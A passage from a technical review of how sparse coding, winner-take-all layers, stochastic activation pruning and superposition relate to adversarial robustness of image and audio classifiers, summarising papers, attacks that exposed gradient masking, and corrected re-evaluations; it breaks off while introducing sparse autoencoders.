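If the atoms are at right angles, ηₛ is zero and the length of the code equals the length of the reconstruction. If ηₛ is close to 1, some combination of atoms has large coefficients but nearly cancels out in the image. Provided that τₛ > 2ν, Sulam and colleagues prove that

‖a(x + v) − a(x)‖₂ ≤ ν / √(1 − ηₛ)

The bound still holds if the active set changes, provided the changes stay within the s atoms that the gap leaves free. Allowing more atoms to change usually enlarges the gap, because the condition then applies only to atoms further from the threshold, but it also raises ηₛ. With both atoms free in the example, η₂ is 0.6 and the code can move up to 1.58 times as far as the input.

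The classifier's label is certain to stay the same if

ν ≤ min(τₛ/2, m√(1 − ηₛ)/c)

where m is the winning class's lead over the runner-up and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. A perturbation can therefore defeat the guarantee by activating too many new atoms or by shifting the existing coefficients too far.

Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so an upper bound replaces it. The simplest bound is ηₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ, where the mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute overlap between any two atoms. Sulam and colleagues tested a synthetic dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054. For this dictionary, the simple bound is informative for up to 19 atoms, because with 20 it exceeds 1. With a coherence of 0.6, it would exceed 1 at three atoms. The experiments use a somewhat tighter bound based on the Babel function, which adds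 up the overlaps between one atom and a group of others.

Convolutional dictionaries contain copies of the same filter at neighbouring positions, and these copies can overlap heavily. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that the coherence conditions may become prohibitive for such dictionaries. Their MNIST model has 256 atoms and a training penalty that pushes the atoms towards right angles to one another.

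### The size of the certified radii

The encoder gap can't be larger than λ, so the certified radius can't exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained MNIST models with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits the L2 radius to 0.10 and 0.15. The theory assumes inputs of length 1 or less. Dividing the larger radius by √784 = 28 gives an L∞ guarantee for a 784-pixel digit of about 0.005 per pixel on the model's input scale. Raising λ further would raise the limit but also make the code coarser and eventually less useful for classification.

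On 200 MNIST test digits, the sparse coding model's certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomised smoothing. Certified accuracy is the share of digits that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier by averaging its decisions over noisy copies of the input. The sparse coding guarantee is deterministic and takes little computation. In the synthetic experiment, PGD attacks changed no labels inside the smallest certified radius, as the theorem implies.

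The guarantee concerns the function the network computes, so stronger attacks cannot invalidate it. However, it depends on the code being the exact minimiser. An LCA that stops after a fixed number of iterations would also need a bound on its remaining error, which, judging by the WARP-LCA figures, can be large.

Sulam and colleagues also bound the difference between the average worst-case loss on training data and on new data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term is the maximum loss multiplied by √((d + 1)p/n), for d input values, p atoms and n training examples. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the square root is about 1.8, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and gives no information about a model of that size. The certificate for an individual input can still be informative.

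Other evidence suggests that cancellation between atoms is common in practice. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Luther and Seung, 2022) attributes the sensitivity of sparse codes to combinations of active atoms that largely cancel. For example, if two atoms have an overlap of 0.95, their difference has a length of 0.32 in the image, but its coefficients, 1 and −1, have a length of 1.41. If both atoms are active, a small image change in the direction of this difference moves the code 4.5 times as far as the image.

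Luther and Seung found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the most similar stored example, performed worse on sparse codes than on the original images. A linear classifier with enough labelled examples performed better on the codes than on the images, but no better than on the output of a random feedforward network. These results show that solving for a sparse code does not by itself make a representation stable. They do not measure worst-case robustness, because the study tested image distortions and not adversarial attacks.

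### Curved responses

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give a geometric reason to expect competition to improve robustness. A unit's iso-response surface is the set of all inputs that produce the same output from that unit. For a feedforward unit this surface is flat, because changing the input at right angles to the unit's weights leaves the output the same. For an LCA unit the surface can curve. In the two-atom example, the first unit's output begins to fall once δ exceeds 0.10. Keeping the output constant would then require more of the first feature, so the surface bends away from the origin.

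Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature in an LCA trained on patches of natural images. For each of 100 units, they examined 600 two-dimensional slices of the input space, with 900 inputs per slice. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to the data, and bent more strongly in dictionaries with more atoms.

A gradient attack on a single unit moves at right angles to the iso-response surface. If the surface is flat, the attack adds the unit's weights to the image, whatever it shows. If the surface curves outward, the attack first moves towards the unit's preferred feature and then along it. Paiton and colleagues infer that, with a curved surface, an attacker must make the image look more like the target, which should take a larger and more meaningful change.

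This argument applies best to an attacker who wants to activate a unit. Because of the same curvature, an LCA unit's output falls under changes that would not affect a feedforward unit, and an attacker could use this to suppress the correct class. A classifier also combines many units, and Paiton and colleagues expect a single LCA layer to help less with deeper classifiers and more complicated data.

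Paiton and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST and on cropped grayscale images from CIFAR-10. They compared a network whose first layer was an LCA with one whose first layer was an ordinary feedforward layer. The two had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy, and Paiton and colleagues also matched them on how closely confidence reflected accuracy. The attack took repeated signed gradient steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. There was no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the attack stopped when the network assigned 90% confidence to that class.

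Over 10,000 test images from each dataset, attacks on the LCA network changed the images more, measured by mean squared distance, in all but one of the comparisons. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with an additional classifier layer. On MNIST, the digits altered to attack the LCA network also looked more like the target class.

The nearest adversarial example may be closer than these distances, which only measure where one attack stopped. Paiton and colleagues did not examine how curvature affects the position of the decision boundary. As the two-atom example shows, a layer that silences units can make a gradient attack take a longer route without moving the boundary. Ruling out this explanation would require attacks that minimise the distance directly and compute the gradient in several ways.

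### How an attacker gets through the inference

A gradient attack on an LCA network has to pass derivatives through hundreds of iterations. The attacker can unroll the algorithm, treating each iteration as a layer, and backpropagate through all of them. This gives the derivative of what the network actually computes, but 100 PGD steps through 1,000 iterations require 100,000 updates of the sparse layer and as many backward steps.

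At the exact minimum, the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the input can be calculated with less computation. If S is the set of active atoms and D_S contains only those columns of D, the derivative of the active coefficients is (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ, except at points where the active set changes. The derivative of every inactive coefficient is zero. This result is correct locally, but it leaves out atoms just below the threshold. A feedforward approximation, Dᵀ, includes those atoms and may find attacks that the exact derivative misses, so there is reason to try both in an adaptive evaluation.

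Transfer attacks avoid the problem by not using the sparse layer's derivatives, but this also makes them much weaker evidence. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) claims robustness to examples built on conventional deep networks. Such examples exploit the weaknesses of the network that produced them, so they may fail on a sparse coding model because its weaknesses are different.

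The attack formula used by Paiton and colleagues includes the gradient of the attacked network's own loss, so theirs was not a transfer attack. The formula doesn't specify whether that gradient passes through every LCA iteration or an approximation. In slides for a later conference paper, Teti lists their study among those whose attacks had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

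### Deep Pursuit

In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) extend sparse coding from one layer to a whole network. They start from the fact that an ordinary layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, already approximately solves a sparse coding problem with non-negative coefficients. Like the feedforward layer in the two-atom example, it multiplies its input by the transposed dictionary and subtracts a threshold. Solving the problem properly takes more iterations.

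An earlier method, layered basis pursuit, solves each layer's problem in turn, so an error in one layer carries over to the next. Deep Pursuit solves for all the layers together by minimising

½ Σⱼ (‖wⱼ₋₁ − Bⱼwⱼ‖₂² + λⱼ‖wⱼ‖₁)

where wⱼ is the activity of layer j, w₀ is the image and Bⱼ is the layer's dictionary. Each update takes account of how well a layer reconstructs the one below and how well the layer above reconstructs it. The method also accommodates skip connections, which carry activity past intermediate layers. These allow a lower mutual coherence for the network as a whole, which in theory makes its code more stable.

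Cazenavette and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM under an L∞ constraint. With enough iterations, Deep Pursuit without skip connections was about as robust as layered basis pursuit. With skip connections it was more robust after only a few iterations. The paper plots its accuracies as curves and describes the attack budgets in the text only as "appropriate values" of ε, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other results.

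The network consists of a fixed number of unrolled iterations, and FGSM differentiates its loss with respect to the input. This attack used the sparse network's own gradient but took only one step, and a single step cannot follow the change in gradient that occurs when a new atom becomes active. In the two-atom example, a one-step attack on the LCA fails, although another attack within the same budget would succeed.

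For both iterative methods, most of the gain in accuracy under FGSM came after the training error had stopped improving, while the feedforward network lost robustness over the same period. Longer training might have made the code more stable, or it might have made the gradient at the original image less informative. PGD with random starts, using gradients computed through all the iterations, would help to distinguish between these explanations. Without that test, the result is evidence of resistance to FGSM only.

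### White-box tests of LCANets

In *LCANets* (2022), Michael Teti and colleagues replaced the front end of convolutional networks with an LCA layer and tested them with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the sparse layer. They describe these as the first such tests of a convolutional network with a sparse coding layer. They tested on CIFAR-10 and two video datasets of human actions, UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

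Networks with LCA front ends were competitive with standard networks in accuracy on undisturbed inputs and significantly more accurate on corrupted images. On UCF-101, in Teti's comparison, which included an adversarially trained network, they remained competitive under a black-box attack but not under PGD with full access to the model. The paper concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

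Much of the LCA layer's apparent robustness came from the limits of the black-box attack, which had to estimate a useful direction from queries. The layer withstood that attack comparatively well, but an attacker who had the layer's derivatives found the adversarial examples that the queries had missed.

Later work has not always distinguished robustness to noise from robustness to adversarial attack. *WARP-LCA* credits LCANets with state-of-the-art robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks, but its own classification experiment tests only Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, with the LCA as a filter in front of three pretrained classifiers. Starting the LCA from a predicted state gave higher accuracy than the usual start at every noise level, with 200 iterations instead of 800. This supports using sparse coding to remove noise, for which the evidence is better than for defending against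 attacks.

Even for noise, the benefit of competition depends on the network. *ConwayNet*, which uses a different inhibition rule without the L1 objective, raised accuracy under noise by at least ten percentage points on every dataset in a shallow convolutional network. Its effect was smaller in a deep residual network whose inhibition layers did not receive the image directly. In a small fully connected network, the comparison changed with training time, because the ordinary version kept gaining robustness and the version with inhibition did not.

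*LCANets++* (2023) tested LCA front ends against white-box attacks on an audio task. It compared a standard convolutional network (CNN) with an LCANet, which has one sparse coding layer, and LCANet++, a new design with several. The table gives accuracy at different attack budgets ε.

| Attack | Network | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CNN | 86.6% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
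| FGSM | LCANet | 93.9% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| FGSM | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| PGD | CNN | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| PGD | LCANet | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

The single sparse layer made the network more accurate on clean recordings but much less robust. At ε = 0.01, PGD reduced the LCANet's accuracy to 2.8% and the CNN's to 38.2%. The LCANet's lower robustness agrees with the video result and with the theory, in which overlapping active atoms can amplify a perturbation. FGSM reduced the LCANet's accuracy only to 26.1% at the same budget, so testing with this one-step attack alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

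LCANet++ appears far stronger, but its results show two signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy under PGD barely changes when the budget triples, and from ε = 0.016 upwards, the one-step FGSM attack lowers accuracy by about 15 to 17 points more than the iterative PGD attack. If both attacks have the same budget, PGD could have reached the FGSM examples, so it evidently searched the permitted inputs poorly. The accuracy of LCANet++ at ε = 0.03 is therefore at most the 41.4% measured under FGSM, not the 56.7% measured under PGD, and a better attack might lower it further. Starting PGD from the FGSM examples, or using a feedforward derivative for the sparse layers, would test this directly.

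Sparse coding can also be combined with adversarial training, a defence with a stronger record. On CIFAR-10, *LCANets* reports that adding an LCA front end to adversarially trained networks significantly increased their robustness to corruptions and attacks. In the UCF-101 experiment, where the sparse layer was used on its own, it gave little protection against a full white-box attack.

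## Winner-take-all layers and randomly dropped activations

The units of an LCA compete over many iterations before the active set settles. A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer selects its active units in a single step by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, as the sparse layers in Ahmad and Scheinkman's noise tests did. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed k-WTA as a defence against adversarial attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*.

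### How a change of winner misleads the gradient

A rectified linear unit's contribution to the next layer shrinks gradually to zero as its activation does. A k-WTA layer can set a unit's output to zero even when its activation is large. With k = 1 and activations (1.00, 0.99), the layer outputs (1.00, 0). If the second activation rises by 0.011 to 1.001, the output jumps to (0, 1.001).

Suppose the next layer multiplies these outputs by weights of 1 and 3 to get the score of a wrong class, which wins if its score exceeds 2. The swap raises the score from 1.00 to 3.003, so a change of 0.011 causes an error. The local gradient does not reflect this, because as long as the first unit wins, the derivative of the score is 1 with respect to the first activation and 0 with respect to the second. An attacker who follows the gradient raises the first activation, which makes the swap less likely.

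The attacker can find the swap by averaging the score over nearby points. If both activations receive independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the second unit wins in 36% of the draws. Raising its activation makes it win more often, so the average score increases smoothly. The table shows the results for three different gradients when the attacker moves each activation by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient's sign.

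| Gradient | Value for the two activations | Activations after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient at the original point | 1, 0 | 1.01, 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Average of the local gradients at noisy points | 0.64, 1.09 | 1.01, 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Gradient of the average score | −26, 27 | 0.99, 1.00 | 3.00 |

Averaging the local gradients shows that the second unit matters, but it misses the jump, because no local gradient includes it. The gradient of the average score does include the jump, and the attacker can estimate it without any derivatives. For a loss L and Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ,

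∇E[L(x + δ)] = E[(L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ] / (2σ²)

For instance, adding δ = (−0.01, 0.01) to the activations gives a score of 3.00 and subtracting it gives 1.01, so this pair of queries moves the estimate towards the swap.

### The case for k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They set k, the number of winners, to a fixed share γ of each layer's units and analysed how often the winners change. Their result applies to a layer with m inputs, random weights and a width of at least the order of (m/γβ) log(m/γβ). With high probability, the set of winners changes for every altered input whose squared distance from the original is at least β times the original's squared length, not counting any change that only rescales the input. In a wider layer, a smaller disturbance is enough to change the winners.

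This theorem explains why an attacker's gradient soon stops being valid, but it doesn't show that the label stays the same. Sulam and colleagues' guarantee for sparse coding depends on nearly all the inactive units staying inactive, whereas a wide k-WTA layer makes changes in the active set almost unavoidable.

Such jumps could also disrupt training. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide layer, different training inputs activate almost separate sets of units, so a weight update changes few of the sets. Training still converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less. To reach smaller values, they first trained with a larger γ, then lowered it in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

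Their main tests used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table gives their results for γ = 0.1, including the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, and the results of a later re-evaluation.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original tests | Robust accuracy, re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU (rectified linear) | 92.9% | 0.0% | not reported |
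| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU (rectified linear) | 83.5% | 43.6% | not reported |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

In the original tests, k-WTA seemed to improve adversarial training by seven points while lowering clean accuracy by less than five. It also scored highest under two other forms of adversarial training and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

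Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking by building adversarial examples on other networks. These transfer attacks were less effective than the white-box attacks. For the k-WTA network with ordinary training, examples built on a different architecture left 62.6% accuracy. The results therefore lacked a common warning sign of masking, but this was only weak evidence against it. Transfer attacks need a source network that closely resembles the target, and even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 13% or even 50% robust accuracy.

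### The attack that averaged over nearby points

Florian Tramèr and three colleagues made that criticism in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which includes the re-evaluation in the table. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they moved an input in a random direction, the network's output stayed roughly constant and then jumped, though the largest change they plotted was only 0.1% of the input range.

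They then estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps of this attack within the original perturbation budget, robust accuracy was zero for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues don't make it entirely clear how they computed the average. They argue for estimating gradients from differences in the loss, but their printed formula averages local gradients. In the two-unit example, only the loss differences reveal the swap. In a deep network, though, averaging the gradients from many small linear pieces might still reveal the overall slope.

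The attack uses 20,000 samples at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten times as long but succeeds equally often. An attacker also doesn't need derivatives. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original k-WTA tests left out an attacker who has the training data and can query the network. AutoAttack covers part of this gap with its gradient-free attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites that attack as a reason why obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results.

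### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes the gradient unreliable through randomness. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, added it to networks that had already finished training. Each time the network runs, SAP does the following in every layer:

1. It gives each activation hⱼ a probability pⱼ equal to |hⱼ| divided by the sum of all the absolute activations in the layer.
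2. It makes r random draws with these probabilities and allows repeats. The chance that unit j comes up at least once is qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.
3. It sets the units that never came up to zero and divides the others by qⱼ, so that each unit's expected output remains hⱼ.

In a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r = 4, the largest unit survives 87% of the time and outputs 4.6 when it does, while the smallest survives 34% of the time and outputs 2.9. The resulting code may not be sparse, because if r equals the number of units, up to 63% of the units in a wide layer survive on average.

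Dhillon and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a player may do best by choosing moves at random so the opponent can't prepare for them. They tested SAP on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network and averaged the network's outputs over several runs. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack that changed each pixel's brightness by one level per step.

| L∞ budget | Dense network, attack on itself | SAP, attack on itself | SAP, examples built on the dense network |
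|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, an attacker who ignored SAP lowered accuracy 26 points further than one who attacked it directly. This is a clear sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues reported the difference and attributed it to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking SAP, but still concluded that SAP protects networks.

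The direct attack averaged 10 gradients per step, which may be far too few. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across random draws. If the noise is Gaussian, one draw has the correct sign 54% of the time, the average of 10 draws 62% and the average of 100 draws 84%. Reaching 99.9% takes about 1,000 draws. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that 1,000 draws for 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors.

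### A re-evaluation that needed correcting

Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning (SAP) with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging 10 gradients at each step. They reported that SAP's accuracy fell to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. For two years, researchers considered SAP broken.

The 0% came from a faulty implementation of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that this implementation ran the network once per image instead of averaging its outputs over many runs. To keep clean accuracy near 83%, it then had to make twice as many draws in each layer as the original, so it dropped fewer units. The 2018 attack didn't work against a correct implementation. Even after more than 10,000 iterations at a budget of 0.031, it pushed fewer than half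 of the images into the attacker's chosen wrong class.

Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples built on the same network without SAP, and 70% were classified as the chosen class. The other images may still be misclassified, so robust accuracy could be lower than 30%. This success led them to a better attack, which drops units on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if none had been dropped. It reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at the same budget.

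The attack works because SAP preserves the expected output of each unit, so the undefended network behaves roughly like the average of all SAP's random versions. Its gradient approximates the one an attacker would otherwise have to estimate from many random draws. The attacker then needs one backward pass instead of hundreds, with no sampling noise. But Dhillon and Carlini warn that substitute gradients often weaken attacks, a problem that also affects surrogate gradients in spiking networks.

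The corrected attack supports the original conclusion about SAP, but the episode shows that a re-evaluation can also be wrong. Reproducing the clean accuracy required an unusual setting, which should have revealed the error. Dhillon and Carlini found the error because the code for both papers was public.

### Sparse images and changed pixels

The sparse Fourier defence relies on sparsity in the image rather than in the network. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, designed it for L0 attacks, which change a limited number of pixels by any amount. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. A few large coefficients usually capture most of the image, but changing a single pixel affects nearly all the coefficients.

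The algorithm uses this difference to separate the image from the attack. It keeps two estimates, one of the image's k largest coefficients and one of the t changed pixels. Both start at zero, and each round updates them from the previous round's values:

1. Subtract the estimated pixel changes from the input, transform the result and keep the k largest coefficients.
2. Turn the previous coefficients back into an image, subtract it from the input and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the pixel changes.

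After the last round, a classifier trained on compressed images labels the reconstruction. Bafna and colleagues prove that if an attacker changes t pixels of an n-pixel image by any amount, the reconstruction error is at most of the order of √(kt/n) times the size of the discarded coefficients. This holds when t is at most of the order of n/k.

This guarantee is too weak to cover the experiments. On MNIST, where n is 784 and k is 40, the proof's condition limits t to less than one pixel, even for the most favourable transform, while the tests allowed up to 55. The defence could still work for larger t, but only experiments could show that.

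In one experiment, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack reduced accuracy to 0% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The correction raised it to 72.8% on MNIST, compared with 99.0% for clean images, and to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 87.8%. The algorithm was given the number of pixels changed in each image. More importantly, the attack targeted only the classifier, not the correction. Bafna and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could attack both, because they considered the correction non-differentiable.

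Tramèr and colleagues found that they could differentiate the correction without any approximation. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the correction and classifier together, and it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels. The published figure for an undefended network is 15, so the defence added no measurable robustness. They measured the number of pixels needed rather than robust accuracy, so their result can't be compared directly with the 72.8%.

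Keeping the k largest coefficients is the same operation as k-WTA, but the ordinary gradient was good enough here, probably because the jumps are smaller. When one coefficient replaces another, both are among the smallest that the algorithm keeps, so the image changes little. The units that swap in a k-WTA layer may have large activations and unrelated outgoing weights, and the resulting change passes through further k-WTA layers.

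Bafna and colleagues also adapted the method to adversarial patches, which cover one region of a photograph. On 700 ImageNet images, a patch lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the correction raised it to 59.7%. The patch was not designed to defeat the correction, and the re-evaluation did not cover this version of the method.

### Later defences

The tests of k-WTA, SAP and the Fourier defence date from 2018 to 2020, but newer work still uses competition and randomness. *ConwayNet* describes a network whose units inhibit their neighbours, and reports some resistance to patches as well as to noise. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels changed 17.0% of this network's correct predictions, compared with 21.3% of the ordinary network's. This modest gain doesn't establish robustness to an attacker who adapts to the inhibition.

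Recent tests of randomised defences include adaptive attacks, though the defences aren't sparse. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its robust accuracy falls as the attacker averages more gradients. Increasing the number of gradient samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, the increase from 10 samples to 20 accounted for 6.3 of those points, so using more than 20 may lower accuracy further.

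Averaging also helps attackers who see only the network's outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) combined averaging with a query attack on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others, but less often against the paper's own defence.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that averaging doesn't remove all the protection randomness gives. The network makes new random draws when it classifies the finished example, so the attack has to transfer to a version of the network it wasn't designed against. This helps if the attacker has only one try, but a network that resists an example 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of resisting it ten times in a row. SAP gains little from fresh draws anyway, because it averages its output over many runs.

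### The contribution of adversarial training

Adversarial training seemed to combine well with k-WTA in the original tests, but the combination was much worse than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 for an adversarially trained dense network, and their attacks did not invalidate its published claims. The combined network kept 0.16% accuracy at about the same budget. The two networks had different architectures and faced different attacks, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 47-point gap.

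Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to the attack used in training. If k-WTA makes this attack less effective, the network trains on weak examples and doesn't learn to resist strong ones. Athalye and colleagues had already found that discretising inputs as a defence weakened adversarial training. A discontinuous layer would need a training attack that works despite the jumps, and the sampling attack that broke k-WTA would take a great deal of computation to run on every training image.

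The evidence for SAP is less complete. A dense network that Dhillon and colleagues trained partly on adversarial examples had 67.5% accuracy under a one-step attack at a budget of 4/255. Adding SAP made little difference at small budgets, so nearly all the robustness at those budgets came from adversarial training. SAP raised accuracy by almost eight points at 16/255 and 32/255, but this too was measured only under a one-step attack with noisy gradients. The erratum gives no result for this combination under the attack that reduced SAP to 0.1%, so the gain may be another effect of masking.

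## Sparse features in transformers and sparse autoencoders

k-WTA and SAP make a layer's activity sparse. A layer with dense activity can also carry sparse information, if each thing it represents is present in only a few inputs. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call such a thing a feature. It is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. It relies on sparsity, because features that are rarely present together rarely interfere. It may also be a cause of adversarial examples, in which case sparse features would make a dense network less robust.

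### Why small changes can add up

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. Feature j has a value xⱼ and a direction wⱼ, and the network's estimate of feature i is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

If n is at most m, all the directions can be at right angles, so each estimate depends only on its own feature. If n is larger, some directions must overlap, as the atoms of a sparse coding dictionary do, and other features leak into the estimate. A negative bias bᵢ removes small leaks. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

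Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 others, and its bias is −0.2. Overlaps typically can't be much smaller when 101 features share 50 dimensions. If one other feature is present with a value of 1, it adds at most 0.1 to the feature's estimate, and the bias removes it. But an attacker can change all 100 features by 0.03, each in the direction that raises the estimate. These changes add 0.3 in total, so the estimate stays positive after the bias is applied, even though the feature is absent. If the 100 changes have random signs, their total effect has a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the bias almost always removes it.

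The extra damage from overlaps depends on the norm that limits the attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker can shift the estimate by up to 0.33 with the overlaps and 0.03 without them. With an L2 budget of 0.3, the attacker can shift it by up to 0.42 with the overlaps and 0.30 without them.

### Correlation and intervention in toy models

Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were in the training data and attacked each resulting network with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's norm. Gradient attacks worked poorly when features were very sparse because most of the ReLUs output zero, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

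This is a correlation between two quantities that changed with the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the same trend in 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They used a different attack, a single L2 gradient step after adding a little noise. They acknowledge that changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure robustness, but argue that this should make the networks with sparser features look more robust.

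Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and networks trained without it had about twice as much overlap between features. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

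Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, intervened on superposition more directly by changing the layer's width. Their linear network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it, and picks the class with the most evidence. Because the correct class can be calculated for any input, they could exclude perturbations that changed the correct class. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

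| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes rises from left to right, which also gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for. Comparing results with similar numbers of classes largely removes this problem. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

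In this network, the best L2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_e is the compressing matrix and w_j and w_k are the network's readout directions for the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The formula also helps explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks. 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features alike, compared with 5% when the features were uncorrelated and the arrangements differed.

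### Superposition in image classifiers

The toy results show that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability, but a large network may have other weaknesses that are easier to attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and attacked them with PGD at an L∞ budget of 2/255. They also measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original class and the one that replaced it.

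| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Correlation between overlaps and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a general loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy but robust accuracy did not. The same figures count against superposition in the last layer as the main cause. Ten dimensions are enough to keep ten classes apart, yet robust accuracy was hardly better than with two. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, about 15% were still classified correctly after it with ten dimensions, compared with 20% with two. The overlaps in the last layer strongly affected which other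 classes an attack disturbed, but removing most of them did not stop the attack. Superposition in earlier layers could still contribute.

Measuring superposition in those layers requires finding the features first. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to describe another network's activations h with a sparse code z:

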